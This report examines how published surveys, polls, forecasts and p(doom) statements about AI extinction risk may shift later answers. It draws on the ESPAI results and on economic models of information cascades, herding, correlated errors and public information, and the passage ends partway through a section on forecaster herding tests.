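# How Published Surveys and Forecasts of AI Risk Affect Later Opinion

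## What do AI risk surveys publish, and how could publication change later answers?

Researchers, pollsters and forecasting websites regularly publish figures for how dangerous people think artificial intelligence (AI) is, with dangers ranging from disinformation and lost jobs to human extinction. Most of these figures are aggregates, single numbers that summarise many people's answers, such as a median, mean, percentage or market price. Newspapers report them, and some people who answer the next survey will have read the coverage, so a later result may partly reflect an earlier one. In this report, feedback means a change in later answers caused by publishing an aggregate of earlier ones.

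Feedback can make changes in these figures over time harder to interpret. If AI researchers grow more worried from one year to the next, the cause may be each other's published answers rather than new evidence about AI. Few studies have tested this for AI risk, so conclusions about it have to rely heavily on work by economists, psychologists and polling researchers, who have studied the same processes for much longer in other settings.

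### Four kinds of published figure

Expert surveys poll people who work on AI. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

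Public polls sample the general population. In an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). That 53% is a share of respondents, while the 5% from ESPAI is a probability. The two are easy to confuse in a headline, but neither can be converted into the other.

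Forecasting sites collect predictions from their users and display a running summary, which Metaculus, one of the largest sites, calls the community prediction. Grace and colleagues note that the site's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and readers treat the price as a probability. Traders on one play-money market have bet on the extinction figure that a later ESPAI would report.

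Individuals also publish their own estimates. A person's p(doom) is an informal name for their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic posted theirs on X as ">10% within the next decade". Tom's Hardware soon put the figure in a headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that other prominent researchers had backed the warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, six years too early. By 16 September a new poll was out, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) presented as coming "in the wake of" such warnings.

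The influence of one person's estimate is not feedback in the strict sense, because the estimate is not an aggregate. But readers see individual estimates and aggregates in the same news stories, so it is hard to tell later which of them influenced an answer.

### The 2023 ESPAI and its headlines

Critics and journalists have argued most over the 2023 round of ESPAI, though AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In October 2023 the team emailed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal) and offered them $50 to take part. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15%.

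AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints three wordings of its extinction question, of which each person received one. Most of the survey's questions went to a random subset of respondents, to keep the questionnaire short. The general version of the extinction question began "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also included any "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version asked about the same outcomes arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and the third added a limit of 100 years. Nearly everyone also answered a separate question about long-run impact. For this question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and divide 100% among five outcomes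 from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the general version, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

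The median is the middle answer when the answers are listed in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, so a minority of very high answers can raise it well above the median, as happened here. Both statistics are correct, so a writer who wants a low number can cite the median of 5%. One who wants a high number can cite the mean of 16.2%, or report that nearly half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. An optimist can report that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

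Journalists chose different results from the survey to report. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that many headlines in January 2024 gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. TIME wrote that a majority of respondents saw a chance of at least 5%. VentureBeat led with the 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within about 20 years, and AI Impacts itself listed the change in timelines first among six findings. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean was more than three times as high. The question asked about extinction or "severe disempowerment", and most short versions omit the second. AI Impacts concedes that this can mislead, because it is unclear how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction.

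Somebody who "saw the survey" before answering a later one may therefore have seen any of these figures, and researchers testing for feedback need to know which.

### How far the question makes the number

In the table, respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about extinction from AI in general gave 5%. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because losing control is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the wordings at random, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain the gap. Naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to picture. Wording had a much larger effect on the timing questions. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all *tasks* by 2047, but it didn't give a 50% chance that machines would be able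 to take over all *occupations* until 2116.

Asking researchers what worries them, instead of asking for probabilities, gives a different picture. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a University College London (UCL) team ran in June and July 2024. The team analysed 4,260 completed questionnaires from researchers who had published AI papers. Respondents were asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and answered in their own words, and the team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of replies, less often than malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

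The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. False information, such as deepfakes, also topped the ESPAI's list of scenarios that deserved concern. The UCL figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI systems will not follow human values or stay under human control, was a separate category with 4.0%. Merged with existential risk, it could reach 7.4%, level with jobs (a little less if some replies fell under both). Karanam, the team's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is not the full story, but the title goes on to answer "Our survey suggests not". A question about people's single greatest worry can't support that answer, because it leaves out anyone who worries about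 existential risk but worries more about something else.

One panel of experts can produce two different rankings of the same risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when the 272 experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth when experts in each field rated severity. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since everyone saw all the risks in the first exercise, but only specialists rated each risk in the second.

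### The dispute over ESPAI's framing

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He argued that asking for the probability of extinction itself promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence. He objected in particular to questions that tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he doubted that most respondents were doing any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism for extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied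 their views are.

AI Impacts replies to the critics in an *FAQ* on its methodology. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit at the extinction questions. If the least concerned 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the question, the median would still be 5%. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so it is unlikely that the figure came from people already deeply worried about AI. AI Impacts adds that its response rate compares well with UCL's, which it puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which is consistent with counting everyone who started the questionnaire.

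This answers the charge of a biased sample better than the charge of a loaded question. Using three wordings of the extinction question can show that the median is stable across them, but all three raise the possibility of extinction and ask for a number. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, defends that choice by arguing that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. Dietterich's point about the assumption on machine intelligence is weaker than it first seems, because only one of the four questions in the table, the one about long-run impact, contains that assumption, and that question produced the lowest mean.

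### From a published figure to a later answer

Feedback requires four steps, in order. Someone publishes a figure, other people come across it, and some of them give it weight, knowingly or not. Someone then questions those people, and their answers reflect that weight.

Suppose a person would answer *x* from their own evidence, but has seen a published figure *p* and gives it a weight *w* between 0 and 1. Their answer is then (1 − *w*)*x* + *wp*. If a share *e* of respondents has seen the figure, and those people are otherwise typical, the mean answer moves by *e* × *w* × (*p* − the mean of *x*). For example, suppose 40% of respondents have seen a published figure of 5% and give it a weight of 0.25, and their own answers would average 15%. The mean answer then falls by one percentage point, to 14%. In this simple case, answers move towards the published figure, so a well-known 5% would tend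 to hold later answers near 5%. Survey results that stay flat over time can therefore reflect the influence of earlier published figures, just as rising results can.

Respondents can see earlier results before they answer a later survey. AI Impacts says that the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. It also says that its invitations link to past surveys, and that one of the links in 2023 led to the 2022 results. AI Impacts says the links could bias who takes part, but judges the effect small because the linked pages do not display extinction risk prominently. Still, a respondent who clicked through to the 2022 results and read far enough would have seen the previous median minutes before answering.

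Pollsters can also use published opinion as the wording of a question. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Two months later YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the same sentence, and 70% did, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The poll can't show how many respondents recognised the sentence.

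Establishing whether exposure changes answers is harder. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about the risk may increase concern, or concerned people may read more about it. The ESPAI respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and had presumably seen fewer published figures, gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because respondents may have chosen 5% as a round number, and headlines also reach people who give the topic little thought.

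### Six ways for an answer to change

Several different processes can produce the same shift in a survey. The examples here are illustrations, except where a source comes with them.

One way publication could change later answers is through learning, when a person treats the published figure as evidence and changes their estimate as far as the evidence warrants. For example, a vision researcher who has never considered extinction from AI might find out that half of 1,321 colleagues put its probability at 5% or more, conclude that the colleagues may know something, and go from an estimate of roughly zero to 2%.

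Anchoring, which requires no such reasoning, is the tendency of people's numerical estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even when that number carries little information. Someone who reads "10%" in a headline might enter 10 in a questionnaire that afternoon, when they would otherwise have entered 3. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring among the known limits of expert surveys. One experiment suggests how strongly it might affect estimates of AI risk. In a 2023 study cited by Grace and colleagues, Karger and colleagues found that college graduates gave existential risk estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing example odds for rare events such as death by lightning. The researchers also had them answer in the form "1 in X", so the difference can't be attributed to the examples alone, and AI Impacts knows of no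 second study that has found the effect.

Herding means giving an answer closer to other people's than one's own information justifies, even after properly taking their answers into account. For example, a forecaster whose analysis points to 20% might submit 7% because the community prediction is 5% and being wrong alone would be embarrassing. Anti-herding means giving an answer further from other people's than that information justifies. A commentator who believes the risk is 20% might announce 60% to attract media attention.

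In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own information, so others learn nothing new from their choices. Suppose nine respected researchers have signed an open letter on AI risk. A tenth has private doubts but signs because nine people seem unlikely to be wrong. An eleventh then sees ten signatures, although the tenth added no information. A cascade differs from herding in that nobody involved is being foolish or timid.

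A bandwagon effect is a shift towards a view caused by finding out that many people hold it. For example, a voter might see that 53% of Americans think AI will probably destroy humanity, and start to agree. This overlaps with learning if the voter takes the majority as evidence, but not if the voter simply likes being on the larger side.

The last process is a change in who responds, which can shift a survey's results without changing anyone's opinion. A researcher who disliked the headlines from one round may delete the next invitation, while colleagues in AI safety may watch for theirs. AI Impacts has seen signs of both. A handful of people wrote to check that safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. The 2024 round also gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who used it said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they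 expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are very weak evidence of how common this motive is.

### Which belief does a survey ask for?

A person can hold two different probabilities for the same event without contradicting themselves. Their independent impression is what they would believe from their own evidence and reasoning if they ignored what others think. Their all-things-considered belief also gives weight to other people's views. Suppose a researcher's own arguments lead to 30%. The researcher knows that the median in a large survey was 5%, sees no reason to think their own judgment is so much better than everyone else's, and settles on 12%.

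By the researcher's own judgment, 12% is the better guide for a decision such as whether to change jobs, but 30% is more useful for pooling opinions. An average of independent impressions counts each person's evidence once, while an average of all-things-considered beliefs counts the old survey again through everyone who deferred to it. A reader who takes the new result as fresh confirmation of the old one is therefore partly counting the same answers twice.

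The ESPAI question, "What probability do you put on", can be read either way. Some respondents will report the 30% and others the 12%, so the published median comes from an unknown mixture of the two. The mixture can also change between rounds. As a survey becomes better known, more respondents have a published figure to defer to, and the median can move even if no one's independent impression changes. Readers can't detect this from the answers alone, because a 12% from someone who deferred looks the same as a 12% from someone who worked it out independently. Delphi organisers collect one set of answers before they show anyone the group's figures and another set afterwards, so they can at least compare the two.

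## When does following others make a group's opinion less informative?

Taking other people's views into account usually makes a person more accurate, but it can leave the group worse informed, because people who follow others pass on less of their own evidence. In 1992 economists described an extreme case, the information cascade, in which people stop passing on any of their own evidence. They had fashions, medical habits and restaurants in mind, so applying their results to AI risk is an inference.

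### How two matching choices can stop a group from learning

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people making the same yes-or-no decision one after another. Each person has one private piece of evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why. For example, they might be deciding whether to sign a statement about AI risk, where signing is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, with even odds at the start. Each person's evidence points to the right choice two times in three, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

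Suppose signing is in fact right. The first person goes by their own evidence and signs with probability 2/3. The second can infer the first person's evidence from that choice. If the second person's evidence agrees with it, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and the coin decides. After two people there are three possibilities:

- Both have signed, with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
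- Both have declined, with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They have split, with the remaining probability of 2/9.

A third person who sees two signatures can work out the odds that signing is right. The first signature moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 in favour. The second is weaker evidence, because the second person may have tossed a coin. After a first signature, the second person signs with probability 5/6 if signing is right and 2/3 if it is wrong, a ratio of 5:4, so the odds rise only to 5:2. If the third person's own evidence points against signing, it halves the odds to 5:4. Signing is still more likely to be right, so the third person signs regardless of their own evidence. The fourth person can work this out too, so they learn nothing from the third signature and sign for the same reason. Everyone after them does the same, so a thousand signatures provide no more evidence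 than the first two.

If the first two people split, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh, as the first did. Each new pair can start a cascade, so one eventually begins. The chance that none has begun after ten people is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. The eventual cascade is wrong if the first two people both choose wrongly, or if they split and a later pair starts a wrong cascade. The probability *q* of a wrong cascade is therefore *q* = 2/9 + (2/9)*q*, which gives *q* = 2/7, or about 29%.

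Watching the others in the queue raises accuracy only to 71%, from 67% for someone who uses only their own evidence. If 101 people instead pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. Even when each person's evidence is right nine times in ten, 6% of cascades are still wrong. The exact figures depend on how people break ties. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that people break ties by following their own evidence. Two matching choices then reveal two pieces of evidence, and when each person's evidence is right two times in three, one cascade in five is wrong.

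Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives a starker example. A hundred diners choose between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has private evidence. Ninety-nine have evidence for B, but the one whose evidence favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second diner's evidence cancels the first's, so the second relies on the original 51% and also chooses A. The third learns nothing from the second's choice and goes to A for the same reason. All hundred end up at A, although their combined evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second diner had followed their own evidence and gone to B, everyone behind them would have gone there too. Banerjee concludes that the diners might all agree, before they knew their places in the queue, to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices.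 Banerjee calls the outcome herd behaviour, but it isn't herding as defined earlier, because every diner makes correct use of what they know.

A cascade contains so little evidence that a small amount of new information can break it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough, even after millions of people have joined. Opinion in a cascade could therefore look settled and then change quickly and sharply without a large discovery. However, a weak public report that comes out before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the early choices then reveal less about people's private evidence.

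Cascades are harder to identify in real cases than in the model. Around 1970, surgeons in New England removed tonsils six times as often as surgeons in Sweden. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible cascade, in which doctors followed their local colleagues, but local training or payment could produce the same pattern. Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest that a patient who wants a second opinion may do well not to tell the second doctor what the first one said.

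### Why published probabilities fit the model badly

This kind of cascade forms only when people choose in sequence, have few options and keep their reasons hidden. Surveys mostly don't meet the first condition. The 2,778 people who answered the 2023 ESPAI did so without seeing one another's answers, so any copying would have to be from earlier rounds or other published figures.

The condition that people's reasons are hidden holds only in part for AI researchers, who publish arguments as well as conclusions. If people could see all the evidence behind earlier choices, contrary evidence would keep accumulating even while everyone acted alike, and would eventually change the group's behaviour. But the 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues shows that wrong cascades can persist when people share only some of their evidence.

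Probabilities differ from the model most in how many answers people can choose from. Suppose people want to minimise the squared gap between their answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their best answer is the probability they believe, and any new evidence changes it at least slightly. Two researchers who have both seen a published median of 5% might answer 4% and 9%. Both may have moved towards 5%, but each answer still shows whether that person's own evidence points above or below the median. A reader who knew how much weight they had given the median could work out what they would have said without it. The review finds that people eventually learn the truth almost perfectly when they can choose from a full range of answers and those who come later can see each one.

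There are exceptions, and some of them resemble survey answers. In one of the review's examples, the scale stops at 0.75, so everyone with a higher estimate gives the same answer. Rounding has a similar effect. If respondents write only 1%, 5% or 10%, those whose evidence supports 4% and those whose evidence supports 6% all write 5%, and readers can't tell them apart. Learning can also be very slow when people see only a noisy average of earlier answers, and a published median is similar.

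Yes-or-no acts fit the cascade model much better. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 3% and one who puts it at 60% could both have signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and their signatures would look identical. The same goes for backing a pause in AI development. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a cascade can start even when people see only a running tally of how many more have adopted than rejected. A signature list leaves out those who declined. In models of this situation described in the review, people who see only the number of adopters, and have no idea how many people chose before them, can cascade towards signing but not towards refusing. If they know roughly how many chose before them, they can take a short list as a sign that many refused, and refuse too.

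### Do people copy as much as the model predicts?

Anderson and Holt tested the model in the laboratory in 1997, using the same two-in-three odds as the worked example. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and a second urn held the reverse. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private and announcing which urn they thought it was. In 56 rounds the earlier guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade, and one formed in 41 of them. In some of these cascades, misleading early draws led later participants to name the wrong urn even when their own ball favored the right one.

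Weizsäcker's 2010 meta-study, which pooled data from 13 such experiments, suggests that people follow others less readily than those results imply. When participants would have earned more by going against their own evidence, they did so less than half the time. The average participant went against their own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2:1, although anything above 1:1 would have justified it. In the worked example, the odds that the third person's contrary evidence is wrong are only 5:4, so the average participant would have stuck with it and the cascade would not have started there.

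This stubbornness costs the participant money but gives the people who guess later one more piece of real evidence. It is therefore a reason to expect fewer and better-informed cascades than the theory predicts. That reason is weaker for AI risk, because participants in these experiments knew exactly how reliable their draw was, and nobody knows how reliable their own estimate of extinction risk is. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people less sure of their own judgement gave more weight to other people's. Participants in the urn experiments also chose between only two options, and separate experiments have studied numerical estimates.

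### Counting the same evidence twice

Cascades may be rare in surveys of probabilities, but a milder problem still occurs when many people have taken account of the same published figure. Their answers share any error in that figure, and averaging the answers can't remove it.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* people each give an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. If the errors were unrelated, the average of *m* equally accurate people would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

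*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Their answers therefore provide no more evidence about the risk than ten independent answers would.

| Respondents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

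Recruiting more people soon stops helping, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

Modest deference can produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose every respondent gives a published figure a weight of 0.25 and their own estimate a weight of 0.75, and the figure's error is typically as large as a respondent's own. If all these errors are unrelated, the correlation between two answers is 0.25²/(0.25² + 0.75²), which is 0.1. The result depends heavily on how accurate the published figure is. If its error variance were only a hundredth of a respondent's, the correlation would fall to about 0.001, and the thousand answers would be as informative as about 470 independent ones. Nobody can check which case applies to forecasts of human extinction, because there is no outcome to compare the figure with.

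The formula measures how well an average tracks the truth, not how well a survey measures opinion. All 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general extinction question still count as evidence of what AI researchers think. Published figures are only one source of correlation. Researchers read the same papers, train in the same departments and answer identically worded questions, so their errors would be correlated even if nobody had published a survey. Errors can be correlated even when answers vary widely, because a shared error can shift every answer by the same amount and leave the spread unchanged.

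Readers can make matters worse by treating information from others as independent when it isn't, which economists call correlation neglect. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes it as a kind of double-counting. Suppose a newspaper quotes a survey median of 5%, a forecaster who started from that median says 6%, and a professor who read about it says 5%. A reader who takes these as three separate estimates is mostly counting the same survey three times. Correlation neglect can also lead people to copy others when a correct reading of the evidence would favor their own information, so it works against the stubbornness that Weizsäcker found.

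### When public information gets too much weight

So far people have wanted only to be right. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, consider people who also want to be close to everybody else, as investors do when they try to guess what other investors will pay. Each person sees a public signal, which everyone shares, and a private one. Let α be the precision of the public signal, meaning one divided by the variance of its error, and β the precision of the private signal. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching others. Morris and Shin show that each person gives the public signal a weight of

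α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

If the signals are equally precise and *r* is 0, the public signal gets a weight of 0.5, which is the weight its accuracy justifies. If *r* is 0.75, it gets 0.8. The weight rises because everyone has seen the public signal, which makes it a better guide to what other people will do, even though it is no better as evidence about the world.

The extra weight magnifies any error in the public signal. Morris and Shin find that a more precise signal can leave people further from the truth on average, but only when *r* is above 0.5 and α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). Commentators took the result as an argument for central banks to say less.

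In the main reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) accepted the model and checked when greater public precision would do harm. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is never larger than 1/8, so greater precision does harm only if the public signal is less than an eighth as precise as one person's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on data than any private investor. A public signal as precise as a private one is always better than none.

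Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both points in a rejoinder, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but added that private signals may already share the errors of the conventional wisdom. A central bank looks to markets for information, but the more it has shaped market participants' beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". James and Lawler (2007) later argued in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that the original warning becomes much stronger once the model includes the central bank's policy actions as well as its announcements.

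Svensson's threshold gives little reason to worry about people who answer AI risk surveys. A published average should easily be more than an eighth as precise as one respondent's opinion, because the effective-sample formula implies that the average of many equally accurate people is at least as precise as one of them. Anonymous respondents also gain little from matching one another, so *r* is probably close to 0 for them. It may be higher for executives or politicians, who have to coordinate with others in public.

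Relying on a public signal, such as a published forecast, can make a group's average answer less accurate. Morris and Shin point out that private errors tend to cancel in an average, while the error in the public signal remains however many people take part. Suppose 1,000 people each have a private signal as precise as the public one. The average is most accurate if each person gives the public signal a weight of 1/1,001, but a person who wants their own answer to be as accurate as possible should give it a weight of one half. If everyone does that, the average has an error variance of about a quarter of one private signal's, compared with a thousandth if everyone ignores the public signal. A person can therefore be right to defer to a published figure and still make the next survey less useful, which is the practical case for asking people for their independent impressions.

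### Availability cascades and media coverage

None of these models includes news coverage. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) comes closest to describing how coverage of a risk might lead to more coverage. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices a fear, the danger becomes easier to think of and so seems more plausible. More people then voice the fear, reporters cover it more, and the danger becomes even easier to think of.

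Kuran and Sunstein describe two reasons people follow others' opinions. Some people learn from what others appear to believe, while some adjust what they say in public to remain socially acceptable, whatever they privately think. Activists, whom the article calls availability entrepreneurs, may try to start this process deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State and the scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, where they judge that public alarm went well beyond the evidence. These are case histories, so they can show how the process might unfold but can't establish how much of the alarm it caused.

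The availability cascade fits AI risk better than a queue of signatories does, because it requires only repetition, not a strict order or a yes-or-no choice. It may apply especially well here because nobody can remember a human extinction, so people recall films, warnings and numbers instead. Figures such as "5%" or "more than 10%" are easy to remember and to put in a headline. An availability cascade would produce headlines, endorsements and a poll like those that followed the Anthropic researcher's estimate in September 2026, but so would a sound warning that journalists reported properly.

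The label therefore doesn't show whether a fear is exaggerated. Kuran and Sunstein accept that availability campaigns may bring social benefits as well as harm, and people who want a danger to seem remote can campaign too. Kuran and Sunstein's remedies include an accessible scientific database, so that people rely less on popular misperceptions. Such a database can hold toxicity tests and accident records for chemicals, but there is no accident record for extinction from AI. Much of the material on that risk would be expert opinion, which may itself reflect the coverage the database is supposed to correct.

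People may repeat a published figure because they learned from it or because it made a view they already held respectable, and these two motives lead to different predictions. Suppose a researcher has long believed the risk to be 10% but kept quiet, and then reads that nearly half of their colleagues put it at least that high. They may start saying 10% in interviews, although their belief hasn't changed. If published figures work mainly by making a view respectable, signed statements and interviews should shift more than anonymous survey answers do. If people are learning from the figures, the anonymous answers should shift as well.

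## Do professional forecasters move towards published forecasts?

Professional forecasters of company earnings, economic growth or exchange rates publish dated predictions, can look up each other's, and eventually learn the outcomes. Researchers can therefore check whether forecasters give the published average, usually called the consensus, more weight than it deserves. The studies disagree, and many of the recent ones suggest that forecasters give it too little weight, which is called anti-herding. None of the studies covers AI risk, so applying their findings to it is an extrapolation.

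### Why a forecaster might not publish an honest estimate

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, consider two managers who decide one after the other whether to invest. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, while poor ones see only noise, and nobody knows yet which managers are able. If both make the same choice, their employer takes this as a sign of ability and can attribute a failed investment to bad luck, an excuse that a manager who fails alone doesn't have. The second manager therefore copies the first, even when their own evidence favors the opposite choice. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, show that copying can arise in this model even if able managers' evidence isn't correlated.

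Managers in this model choose between two options, but most forecasters publish a number. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) found that concern for reputation gives them a reason to move that number towards what everybody already believes. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, a forecaster's private analysis points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 4%, and clients who assume honesty can infer from it that the private analysis pointed to 6%. But the forecaster expects growth of 4%, so they also expect their analysis to look two points too high. If they publish 3% instead, clients will infer that the analysis pointed to 4%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects.

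Clients who understand this will stop taking forecasts at face value. In the model, forecasters can then credibly convey whether their evidence points above or below the public expectation, but not by how much. Their forecasts become vaguer but are not systematically too close to the consensus. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested a laboratory version in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. People reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also behaved in ways it does not predict.

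A contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins the prize, or the headline, has the opposite effect and pushes forecasts away from the consensus. In the same example, 4% has the best chance of being right, but rivals' forecasts will bunch closer to the 2% that everyone expects. Moving a little towards 6% reduces accuracy only slightly, and a forecaster who wins shares the prize with fewer people. With a very large number of competitors, the forecast in the model is about 4.5%.

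Most forecasters probably feel both pressures. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine them in one model, where forecasters do best by reporting honestly only if the two pressures cancel out. They fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth from Business Week's yearly survey between 1972 and 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate, which suggests that the pressure to win the contest mattered more.

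That estimate is probably too high. The model assumes the same public expectation every year, so when news of a recession lowers everyone's forecast at once, the calculation treats the news as private information. The fitted numbers imply that forecasts in any one year should have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, but the actual standard deviation averaged 0.84. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical assumptions are unrealistic, and that overconfidence could also explain the result.

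### Why similar forecasts prove little

Forecasters read the same statistics and news, so even their honest forecasts will be similar, and similarity alone does not show herding.

Honest forecasts can even be similar and badly wrong. Suppose growth typically differs from the public expectation by 2 percentage points, and each forecaster's private analysis is typically wrong by 6. An honest forecaster should then give the private analysis a weight of only one tenth. The forecasts will typically differ from their average by 0.6 points but miss the outcome by 1.9. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which Guedj and Bouchaud took this combination of close agreement and large errors as a strong sign of herding, but in this example it arises without anyone looking at anyone else's forecast.

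### A test that uses the outcomes

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that avoids this problem. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is 100 cents a share. After considering everything, including the consensus, an analyst concludes that earnings are equally likely to come in above or below 110. If the analyst publishes 110, that forecast should prove too high half the time. If the analyst herds and publishes 106, it will prove too high less than half the time, and if the analyst anti-herds and publishes 115, it will prove too high more than half the time. If the analyst's uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cents, the rates are 34% for 106 and 69% for 115.

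The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus. The test therefore needs two proportions: the share of above-consensus forecasts that prove too high, and the share of below-consensus forecasts that prove too low. Their average, *S*, should be 0.5 if forecasters are honest, lower if they herd and higher if they anti-herd. For example, suppose 60 of 100 forecasts above the consensus prove too high, and 58 of 100 below it prove too low. Then

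*S* = (0.60 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.59

which points to anti-herding.

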